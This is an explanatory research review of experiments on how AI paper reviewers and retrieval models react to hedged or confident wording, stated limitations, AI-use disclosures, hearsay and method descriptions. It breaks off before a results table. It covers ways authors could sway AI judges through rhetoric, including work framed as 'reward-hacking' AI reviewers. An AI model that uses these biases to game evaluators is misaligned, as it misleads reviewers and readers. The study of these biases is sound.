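Six AI reviewers each read one version at a time, without figures or appendices, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that it couldn't include the conference's acceptance decisions.

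| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious | Mean score, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 5.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 7.12 |
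| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.02 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 6.28 |

All six models favored the confident versions, for accepted and rejected papers alike. The gaps in mean score were modest, from 0.14 to 0.78 points. When each model reviewed the same paper ten times, its scores typically varied by more than that, with standard deviations from 0.48 to 1.24. Chance therefore affects a single paper's score more than tone does, but hedging mostly lowers scores, while chance is equally likely to raise or lower them.

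Even a small shift in score can change whether a paper is accepted. If a score of 5 or more counts as acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers (about 106), and did the reverse for 2.8% (about 14). The figures were 19.6% and 7.9% for GLM 4.7, 15.1% and 10.1% for Gemini, and 5.6% and 1.0% for GPT-5.5. Gemma had a bigger gap in mean score than Claude, but its verdict changed on only one paper because it scored nearly all of them well above the cutoff. The number of changed verdicts therefore depends heavily on how close a reviewer's usual scores are to the cutoff.

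The reviewers also gave separate marks for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. All six tended to mark the confident versions higher on the first three, but only three did so on clarity. That suggests the models thought less of the *science* when the prose was hedged, and weren't just objecting to the style. (A reviewer with a poor overall impression may mark everything down, though, so the separate marks aren't fully independent.)

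Claude had the most lopsided preference for confident prose, even though its scores on the original papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were. No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether people would also have marked down the cautious versions.

### Separating the hedges from the boosters

The confident and cautious versions differ in both hedges and boosters, so the main result doesn't show which of the two changed the scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore made three more sets of papers by automatically adding or deleting words, and gave them to three of the reviewers. The table shows how often each change raised or lowered a paper's score.

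| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% up, 23% down | 6% up, 39% down | 26% up, 40% down |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% up, 15% down | 14% up, 23% down | 28% up, 31% down |
| Boosters added to the cautious version | 7% up, 21% down | 12% up, 23% down | 22% up, 37% down |

Adding hedges lowered scores in all three models, as did adding boosters to cautious papers. Removing boosters clearly changed scores only for Claude. These results seem to fit a penalty for expressing doubt much better than a reward for sounding confident.

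The word-by-word editing weakens that conclusion somewhat. A program that inserts "clearly" into a sentence full of "may" and "appears" will produce some awkward prose, which could lower the score by itself. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, adding about two boosters per 1,000 words lowered scores about as much as adding six hedges. Some of the harm from the added hedges could therefore have come from clumsy insertion. Adding neutral words as a control would have shown how much.

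All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the unmodified papers, by about 0.5 points on average. GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, Claude and Gemini scored them significantly lower, and the other two scored them about the same.

But the cautious rewrites changed the originals more than the confident ones did. The cautious versions gained about 12 hedges per 1,000 words, while the confident ones gained only 1.3 boosters and lost 0.7 hedges, because the originals had few hedges to remove. We'd expect such unequal changes to produce a larger penalty for caution than reward for confidence, even if reviewers cared equally about both.

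Claude and Gemini also preferred the originals to both rewrites, which is odd. Gemini scored even the confident versions 0.55 points lower than the originals, more than twice the difference between its scores for the two rewrites. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 5 was instructed to delete every mention of an appendix. An original that mentions a proof in Appendix B may seem better supported, even if the reviewer never sees the proof. Whatever the reason, comparing the two rewrites with each other isolates the effect of tone better than comparing either with the original.

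Two other experiments also found a penalty for cautious wording, but their results for bold wording differ. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the key claims of 100 papers from ICLR 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, cautious wording lowered scores by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.26 with GPT 5.1, while neutral wording made no significant difference.

In Wang and colleagues' results, bold wording lowered scores by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Both drops were statistically significant, though they describe the scores as nearly identical to those for the originals. GPT 5.1 penalized bold wording almost as much as cautious wording. The judges in the EMBER benchmark also favored plain answers over boosted ones.

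In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers, which five AI reviewers then scored. Making the claims more cautious lowered scores by 0.353 points on average, while making them more assertive raised scores by 0.187. The rewriting models could also reorganize the argument and change how a paper presented its results, so the versions may have differed in more than hedges and boosters.

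Together, the three studies are good evidence that AI reviewers penalize caution, but weak evidence that authors can reliably gain by sounding bolder.

### Native and non-native English

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 rewrite every paper twice, once in the style of a native English speaker and once in the style of a fluent non-native speaker. The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but no grammatical mistakes. The difference in style hardly affected the overall scores. Reviewers favored the native version between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the six preferences was statistically significant.

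To check whether the reviewers could tell the two styles apart, the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 now favored the native version 6.8 times as often, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times, so at least these three models could distinguish the styles. Under the ordinary instructions, four of the six reviewers gave native versions better marks for clarity, where style is relevant, without raising the overall score. They didn't limit the effect of hedges in this way.

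The amount of rewriting doesn't explain the contrast either. The cautious rewrites changed 28% of sentences and the native rewrites 43%, yet the cautious versions lost far more points. When the researchers compared confident non-native versions of papers with cautious native ones, Claude scored the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the cautious version higher for 4%.

When Li and colleagues made the language of papers more or less complex, average scores moved by less than 0.02 points. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,277 journal articles from a British research assessment. In many fields, complex language in the abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with experts' scores. This correlation doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' result, because articles with complex abstracts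 may differ in other ways that raise ChatGPT's scores.

### How far the rewrites changed the papers

The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Since that is about nine times as many as in the originals, the main results may not apply when an author adds only a few hedges.

The absolute counts depend on which words qualify as hedges. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, checked each use of more than 200 expressions by hand and found 14.8 hedges and boosters combined per 1,000 words in 2020 articles from education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. By Macharla Vasu's narrower count, the original papers had 3.4 and the cautious versions 14.3. Yang and Guo's method would probably find many more in the cautious versions too, so the closeness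 of 14.3 to 14.8 doesn't show that those versions hedge a normal amount.

The added-hedge test partly addresses the concern about the number of hedges. It raised the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, about half the level of the cautious versions. Yet papers lost points about as often as they did after full cautious rewriting. Claude, for example, scored 39% of papers lower and 6% higher after the addition, compared with 40% and 6% in the main test. Either most of the penalty appears by seven hedges per 1,000 words, or the awkwardness of the insertions lowered scores further. Seven is still nearly five times the rate in the original papers, and the researchers didn't test smaller additions.

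The researchers used only automatic checks to test whether the rewriting changed the science. Every rewrite scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on two measures of similarity in meaning and vocabulary. These scores suggest that the topic and terminology stayed the same, but they can't show whether a claim became weaker, because even a ninefold increase in hedges barely changed them.

A third measure, AlignScore, was more sensitive. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains how it works:

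1. A program splits one text into sentences and the other into chunks of about 350 word pieces.
2. A small language model estimates how well each sentence agrees with each chunk.
3. The program keeps the best match for every sentence and averages these.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested both confident and cautious rewrites, which scored 0.965 and 0.895. A sentence can lose marks just for containing "may", so the lower score doesn't mean that 10.5% of the facts were wrong. When the researchers removed hedges and boosters before scoring, the cautious versions rose to 0.935 and the confident ones stayed at 0.965. Hedging words therefore account for 0.04 of the original 0.07 gap. The rest could come from hedging phrases missing from the list of words removed, or from real changes of meaning.

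The researchers' samples contain some changes of the second kind. In their paper, they "evaluate" the rewrites, but in the cautious version they "attempt to assess" them, which leaves open whether they succeeded. The confident version also turns a requirement into a finding by changing "should preserve" the original's content to "preserves" it. A reviewer could fairly give these versions different marks. Matching the content of two texts is difficult in any test of this kind, and having experts read a sample of the pairs would have helped here.

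In a real paper, "appears to" may be the only sign of something the authors know and reviewers don't, such as how often a result disappeared when they reran the experiment. Claude Opus 5 had no such information, but its reviewers couldn't tell. How much reviewers should discount hedged findings is unknown, because none of these experiments measured how much less often such findings hold up. The experiments do show that reviewers gave lower marks for evidence even though the tables and numbers were supposed to be the same.

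The wording of the reviewers' instructions had little effect on the penalty for caution. Claude still preferred confident versions under two shorter prompts, tested on a subset of 126 papers. Li and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but cautious claims still lowered scores by 0.366 points, compared with 0.339 under the standard prompt.

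Hedges don't always lower a paper's score. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 papers after reading an AI review of each, and scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The rewrites contained more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust". They sometimes also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so the gain could have come from several sources. The rewriting models had seen the reviews, so they might have added some of the hedges where the reviewer had objected to an overstated claim. Hedges that fix overstatements could help a paper even if the same number spread throughout the text would hurt it.

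## Research papers that state their limitations or their use of AI

Adding "may" and "appears" throughout a paper weakens many claims a little, whereas a stated limitation such as "We tested only English text" does not weaken the English results. AI reviewers marked papers down for cautious wording, but they might treat an explicit admission differently. Many conferences now require authors to describe the limits of their work, their use of AI, or both.

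### Reviews that repeat the authors' admissions

An early warning came from Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, who collected 500 machine-learning papers that stated their limitations. They compared each paper's limitations with its human reviews and with a review by GPT-4o. To measure the overlap between two texts, they used a procedure from earlier research:

1. GPT-4o lists the main criticisms in each text.
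2. It pairs up similar criticisms and rates each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. Pairs rated 7 or higher count as matches.
3. The researchers divide the number of matches by the number of criticisms in one of the texts.

By this measure, the AI reviews overlapped with the papers' stated limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. In one example, researchers presenting a new training method acknowledged that they had relied mainly on one benchmark, hadn't fully tested larger models, had mostly used fixed settings and couldn't explain why the method worked. The AI review listed all four as weaknesses. Three other models from 2024 also repeated stated limitations more than human reviewers did.

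A model that repeats a paper's stated limitations may not give the paper a lower score. Ye and colleagues counted criticisms and didn't compare scores with and without the limitations. They asked the model for reasons to reject the paper, so it had to find some, and the authors had already listed limitations it could use. A minor admission could even help a paper if it replaced a more serious criticism. Ye and colleagues worried that authors would exploit the repetition by admitting to a missing experiment, running it while they waited for the reviews and then answering the criticism at once.

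The low overlap for human reviewers is also ambiguous. They may have given the limitations less weight, or they may have seen no point in repeating limitations that the paper had already stated.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did look at scores. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 human-written papers, those with more negative words in their abstracts tended to score lower. But this compared different papers, and the low-scoring ones were often about subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. Negative words that describe a paper's subject aren't admissions of flaws in its method. In AI-written papers, more negative words went with higher scores, so the words themselves can't be the whole explanation.

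### Deleting the admissions

A researcher can test whether admitting a limitation or the use of AI hurts a paper's review by removing the admission and having the same model review the paper again. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) did this with 21 papers and three recent models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All three had reviewed the papers before without recognizing them, which matters because a model that recognizes a paper may also remember whether it was good.

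Guo made two shortened versions of each paper. The first left out the authors' statements of limitations, failures and negative results, typically about 1,300 characters or 200 words. The second left out a similar amount of background text, to allow for the effect of shortening. The models then estimated each version's percentile among all submissions, with 100 as the strongest. The table shows how much lower or higher the first version ranked than the second.

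| Reviewer | Average change in percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | −1.1 | −2.5 to +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −1.4 | −4.0 to +0.8 |

If the models penalized admissions, the papers' scores should have risen when the admissions were removed. On average they fell slightly. Both intervals include zero, so the admissions may have helped a little or made no difference. Judging by the upper ends of the intervals, admissions are unlikely to lower the scores of papers like these by more than 0.1 points on average with the GPT models, or 0.8 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also favored accepting the same four papers with and without the admissions.

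These limits apply to the average, and individual papers' scores changed more. With the GPT models, two papers scored at least 3 points higher without their admissions, and four scored at least 3 points lower. Some of that is noise, since two reviews of the same unedited paper typically differed by 2 points.

Twenty-one papers is a small sample, and halving the width of the intervals would take about 84. The sample also came from a pool of 27 papers, 15 of which had won awards. Reporting a failed experiment probably does little harm to an excellent paper, but it might hurt a borderline one more. Because Guo removed limitations and negative results together, a penalty for one could have canceled out a reward for the other.

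The narrow interval for the GPT models offers limited reassurance, because these models scored award-winning papers and ordinary submissions almost the same. GPT-6.1 Sol gave both groups a median percentile of 56.5, and GPT-6 Astra gave them 59 and 58. A model whose scores barely reflect the qualities that won a paper its award may not respond to a paragraph of limitations either. Opus 5.5 put the award-winning papers at 51 and the ordinary ones at 45, so a penalty of at most 0.8 points is small compared with that six-point difference.

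Deleting an admission doesn't remove the flaw, which a careful reviewer may still find. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide to writing about limitations, reports that NeurIPS, another leading conference, warns authors in its checklist that a paper may be more likely to be rejected if reviewers find a limitation the authors didn't acknowledge. The slight fall in percentiles is consistent with that warning, but it could also be chance.

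### Newer reviewers praise honesty but accept fewer papers

Guo also sorted the strengths that AI reviewers listed for 24 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 18% of its reviews. Claude Opus 5 and later Claude models, released from July onward, did so in 50% to 67% of theirs.

Guo's prompt did not ask for this praise, so the newer models probably learned to give it in training. By contrast, a prompt in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, includes the NeurIPS-style advice that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

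Although these models praised honesty, the later versions favored accepting few papers. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. Ninety-five papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went the other way. Google's models changed about as much: Gemini 3.8 Flash favored accepting 68% of 60 submissions and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. Switching from confident to cautious wording lowered acceptance by a net 18 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An author's wording may therefore matter much less than which version of the model reviews the paper.

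The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles on 57 papers. If each had accepted its own top 30%, they would have agreed on about 83% of the papers, compared with 57% when Guo used their raw ratings. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how good a paper had to be for acceptance.

Opus 5.5's reviews also listed more weaknesses than Opus 4.6's. After Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, the median was 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. Most of the extra criticisms had some basis in the papers. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

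When reviewing papers, newer language models often criticize material in the appendix, which human reviewers rarely do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) examined reviews of papers with long appendices. Around 60% to 70% of the weaknesses listed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with less than 30% for the older GPT-5 and 8.4% for human reviews from before AI help became common.

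The 4.5-fold figure from 2024 may therefore be out of date. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the limitations that papers stated, whereas a model that finds 27 weaknesses has less need to. It could still repeat every stated limitation, but neither Guo nor Ghosh and colleagues measured whether the newer models do.

### Saying that AI did the work

From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on how the authors used AI. A statement such as "We used AI to write the code" is a disclosure rather than a hedge, because it expresses no doubt about the results and names no gap in the evidence. It is a little like the caretaker's "I'm no plumber", since it describes where a claim came from and leaves readers to decide whether that matters. But it isn't self-deprecating, because using AI doesn't imply that the work is poor.

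Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested how these statements affect ratings. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced only the text of the AI-use section. Depending on the version, the authors had:

- used no AI
- used it only to polish the writing
- used it to write code and edit the paper
- used it for research help, such as feedback on the design and analysis of the results
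- had an AI agent plan and run the experiments, analyze the results and draft the paper, while they reviewed each step
- left everything to AI, including the ideas.

Some other versions named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models, which either gave only ratings or wrote a review before giving them. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating and writes no text.

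The researchers found no significant penalty for stated AI help with writing, code or research. Average ratings were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than for the same papers with the no-AI statement, and no 95% interval included a penalty larger than 0.21 points. The table shows the changes when the statement said AI did more of the work.

| Reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, review first | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, review first |
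|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when AI had done everything. The agent statement lowered ratings significantly only with Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Writing a review first usually reduced the penalty, most of all for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose penalty for a fully AI-made paper fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps a model that has to discuss a paper's strengths and weaknesses gives less weight to a statement about AI use.

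To test whether such penalties could change decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. All the papers started with the no-AI statement. The researchers then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement and checked whether it was still accepted. Since a paper can be rejected by chance on a second review, they subtracted the share of papers rejected when the same model reviewed them again with the statement unchanged.

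For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the agent statement raised the rejection rate among the accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points. The increase was 13 points for Jev, 16 for Argon and 18 for Sonnet when they gave only ratings. When the language models wrote reviews first, it was 8 points for Argon and 10 for Sonnet, though Sonnet's increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

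The way a conference uses the ratings can matter even more. If it averaged Jev's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the increase would be 77 points instead of 13. This average can fall anywhere between two steps of the scale, and the agent statement lowered it for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so a small drop was enough to push them below it. (In this simulation only one paper at a time discloses an agent. If every paper did and all lost the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change.)

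Leysen and colleagues seem too quick to call the penalty a bias on the grounds that the papers were otherwise identical. They think a doubtful reviewer should check the evidence, code and data instead, but a reviewer usually can't check everything, and if experiments run by AI agents contain more hidden errors, the disclosure is evidence about the results. A fair discount would depend on how much more often those results are wrong, which the study didn't measure. The statement giving AI all the work was also the only disclosure of AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility for the content, and a reviewer could reasonably object to that even without objecting to the use of AI.

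The agent statement was also blunter than most real ones. Of the 160 real statements that the researchers read, 24 described AI doing research largely on its own. These usually used vaguer terms, such as that AI "helped" run experiments. The study may therefore overstate how much an ordinary disclosure hurts a paper.

No human reviewers rated these papers. In a related experiment, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026, *LLM or Human?*) showed machine-learning experts abstracts that were written by people, generated by AI or edited by AI. The experts rated all three kinds higher when they knew an abstract's origin than when they had to guess it. When unsure, they focused on looking for signs of AI. This suggests that openness about AI use can help with expert readers, but the experiment compared knowing with guessing, so it doesn't show that disclosing AI use leads to higher ratings than truthfully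 saying no AI was used.

### Why cautious wording might cost more

Cautious wording lowered the scores given by all six reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, but stating limitations did not detectably lower them. Several explanations are possible, and the experiments don't show which is correct.

A limitation usually gives a specific reason for doubt, while a hedge such as "our method appears to work" gives none. Human readers lost more trust in a number when it came with a vague warning than when it came with a range. *BAGELS* (2025), a benchmark for extracting and generating limitations, warns that authors who must include a limitations section sometimes fill it with generic or irrelevant points. If specificity protects a paper, generic sections should do more harm than specific ones, but Guo didn't compare the two.

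Limitations sections are also expected. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined two leading language technology conferences, which made the section mandatory in 2022 and 2023. Of the 15,944 papers accepted between then and 2025, only 95 lacked a separate section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. When nearly every paper has a limitations section, including one is almost no evidence of the paper's quality. A paper with nine times the usual number of hedges, like the cautious rewrites, stands out much more.

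Rarity could also explain the AI-use results. Help with writing was the most common disclosure in the real statements, and it drew no penalty. Use of agents was less common, and some reviewers penalized it. No real paper gave AI all the credit. But the rarer disclosures also gave AI a larger role, so the penalty could instead reflect doubts about the work.

The amount of text changed might also matter. The cautious rewrites changed sentences throughout a paper, whereas Guo typically deleted about 200 words. But length can't be the full explanation, because the 43-word statement about an AI agent lowered Gemini 4 Argon's scores by 0.48 points, about as much as all the extra hedging lowered some reviewers' scores.

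Finally, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used older models as reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer models in the deletion test may have become more tolerant of hedges too. The growing praise for honesty makes this plausible, at least for Claude. But newer models aren't more tolerant of every admission. Gemini 4 Argon penalized the agent statement, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant penalty. A simple check would be to give Opus 5.5 the cautious rewrites. If it marked them down while still ignoring stated limitations, model version couldn't explain the difference in results.

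## Hedged evidence in AI search and fact-checking

An AI reviewer usually reads one paper at a time, but an AI search tool reads several web pages at once. When the pages contradict one another, its answer depends on which ones the model gives more weight. Automated fact-checking systems similarly search for evidence about a claim, read what they find and rate the claim true, false or undecided. If models discount hedged sources, they could favor a confident page over a cautious one even when the cautious one is right.

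### Early tests of what persuades a model

In one of the first tests on real web pages, style affected models' answers much less than relevance did. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked five models contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, the model received passages from two web pages that supported opposite answers and was told to rely only on them. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and recorded its win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

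Passages that closely matched the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. Adding "The following text is about the question" and the question itself to the start of a passage raised its win rate substantially, but rewriting a passage to sound extremely confident did not. Changes of style had a neutral or negative effect compared with a dummy edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

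If hedges had substantially reduced these pages' influence, deleting them should have helped. But the pages may not have hedged much, and the confident rewrites were also slightly less relevant to the question. Their longest run of words shared with the question averaged 2.17 words, compared with 2.41 for passages that had only gained an author's contact details. That drop in relevance could have hidden a small gain from the confident wording.

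Assertive wording did seem to matter in another study from that year. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested six sizes of Pythia with statements about 122 kinds of fact. Some statements were plain, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", and others added "definitely". The researchers scored a statement's persuasiveness by how much it changed the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

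persuasion = sum over answers of p(answer, after the statement) × log(p(answer, after) / p(answer, before))

Suppose a model initially gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each, and a statement raises "yes" to 80%. The score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A statement that changes nothing scores 0.

Adding "definitely" tended to raise the score on yes-or-no questions but not on open ones, such as what the capital is. However, the score doesn't show which answer the model moved toward. A statement that moved the model to 80% "no" would also score 0.19, whichever answer the statement supported. When Du and colleagues checked the score on one model, statements that persuaded the model scored significantly higher than those that left its answer unchanged for 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. So "definitely" tended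 to raise the score on the type of question where the score was a worse guide to belief. The researchers suggest that a model may associate "definitely" with the word "yes".

This experiment tested boosters such as "definitely". The AI judges in EMBER penalized both boosters and hedges, so even if boosters helped here, that wouldn't imply that hedges such as "perhaps" hurt.

### Hedges in real evidence

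Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) looked at hedges directly in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated with 5,490 passages of evidence, mostly from web searches. People labeled each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient to settle it.

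Hedging was common in this evidence. The researchers found a hedge word in 36.5% of passages and a hedging discourse marker, counted from a separate list, in 52.3%. In CounterFact, an artificial dataset that many researchers use to study how models treat evidence, both figures were below 0.1%. A model's behavior on such artificial evidence is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a typical search result.

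To measure how far a model used a passage, Hagström and colleagues compared its probabilities for "true", "false" and "none" with and without the passage. They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, counted it as positive if it fitted the passage and negative if it didn't, and averaged the three. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probabilities change like this:

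- "False" rises from 30% to 70%, which is 0.57 of the possible rise.
- "True" falls from 50% to 20%, which is 0.60 of the possible fall.
- "None" falls from 20% to 10%, which is 0.50 of the possible fall.

The passage's score is the average, 0.56. A score of 1 means the model fully adopted the passage's verdict, and a negative score means it moved away from that verdict.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They describe the correlations between the score and individual text features, including hedging, as surprisingly small. A passage's source mattered more. Both models made more use of refuting passages when they came from fact-checking websites, perhaps because those sites use assertive language and get to the point. But fact-checkers also address the claim directly and often give several arguments, so relevance could explain the result too.

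This is weak evidence that hedges don't matter. A program marked a passage as hedged if it contained any expression from a list, even if the hedge concerned a side issue. Longer passages are more likely to contain a hedge, and Llama made less use of long refuting passages, so length could create or hide a correlation between hedging and use. A stronger test would change only the hedges in a passage.

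### Hearsay and hedges

The closest thing to such a test is Jhang's comparison of the same information introduced by "someone said" and by "you learned". Models' beliefs moved less after "someone said" in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

Reported speech passes on another person's claim without vouching for it, so it differs from a hedge like the caretaker's "I think", which expresses the speaker's own doubt. In "Someone said the leak is in the upper valve", the person being quoted may have been certain. A reader who discounts hearsay is doubting an unknown speaker or the chain of communication.

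Each of Jhang's test items had a short scene, a statement that might be true of it, a fact that made the statement more likely, and a fact that made it less likely. Jhang illustrates the task with a scene of wet ground and people holding umbrellas, which suggests rain until we learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. The model estimated the statement's probability separately after each fact. Jhang measures movement as half the difference between the two estimates. If a model estimates 80% after the supporting fact and 30% after the opposing one, its movement is 25 points.

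| Model | Movement after "you learned" | Reduction after "someone said" | Share of movement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 3.1 points | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 points | 4.1 points | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 points | 8.9 points | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 points | 0.9 points | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 points | −0.6 points | none |

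The last two models are the exceptions, and neither of their differences was statistically significant.

Suppose a reader thinks a remark has probability q of being true, and would learn nothing from it if it were false. The remark should then move the reader's belief q times as much as it would if it were certain to be true. On that assumption, these reductions roughly imply that gpt-6.1-sol acted as if an anonymous remark were 79% likely to be true, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as if it were 86% likely and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as if it were 69% likely. None of these is obviously unreasonable, and because the scenes are invented, there is no record of how often anonymous remarks in them are right to compare these figures with.

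The calculation also treats "you learned" as neutral, but people normally say someone "learned" something only if it's true. Part of the gap could therefore be extra belief after "you learned" rather than a discount on "someone said". Presenting the fact with no introduction would have separated the two effects.

Some of the change didn't look like a sensible discount. In all seven set-ups for which Jhang compares the rates, hearsay made a model more likely to move in the *wrong* direction. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of such moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 7.9% to 12.5%. A reader who merely doubted the speaker would move less far without changing direction. (Some of these reversals could be noise, since smaller movements are easier for random variation to overturn.)

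The reduction also differed between supporting and opposing facts. When a supporting fact came from "someone", gpt-6.1-sol's estimate rose by 23.3 points instead of 25.9. When an opposing fact did, its estimate fell by 16.5 points instead of 24.7. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on low effort showed the same pattern, but OLMo-2, a small open model, showed the opposite. If the pattern holds outside these invented scenes, models would discount secondhand evidence against a claim more than secondhand evidence for it, which would be a problem for anyone writing a correction. Jhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and didn't test it statistically.

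Models may handle hearsay less consistently in other languages. Jhang cites work by Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) on Turkish, in which a verb ending can show how a speaker came to know something. In their task, people responded consistently to a source's credibility, while the models' responses were unstable and often in the wrong direction.

### Four sources that disagree

Describing a method can increase a source's influence on a model far more than any of these changes in wording. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different figures for the same quantity, which was either a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the share of a county's people with a disease. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst on the team and a third party such as a customer. The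 model then had to give its own best estimate.

Only the analyst's way of presenting the figure changed. On customer retention, the main versions were:

- **Bare claim:** The analyst's model gives "around 75% retention".
- **Method:** The analyst also mentions 18 months of sales data, 2,400 accounts and a statistical correction.
- **Method with valid statistics:** The analyst adds a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%.
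- **Method with impossible statistics:** The interval is 74.97–75.03%.
- **Misplaced jargon:** The analyst describes a technical procedure that doesn't suit the question.

The fourth version is impossible because a survey of 2,400 accounts can't be that precise. If 75% of customers stay, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need roughly 8 million accounts.

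Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 46%, the index is 0, because it has ignored the analyst. If it answers 75%, the index is 1. If it answers 60.5%, halfway between the two, the index is 0.5.

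The table shows the results when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, averaged over the three scenarios. The last column shows how much the index rose when a method and valid statistics replaced a bare claim.

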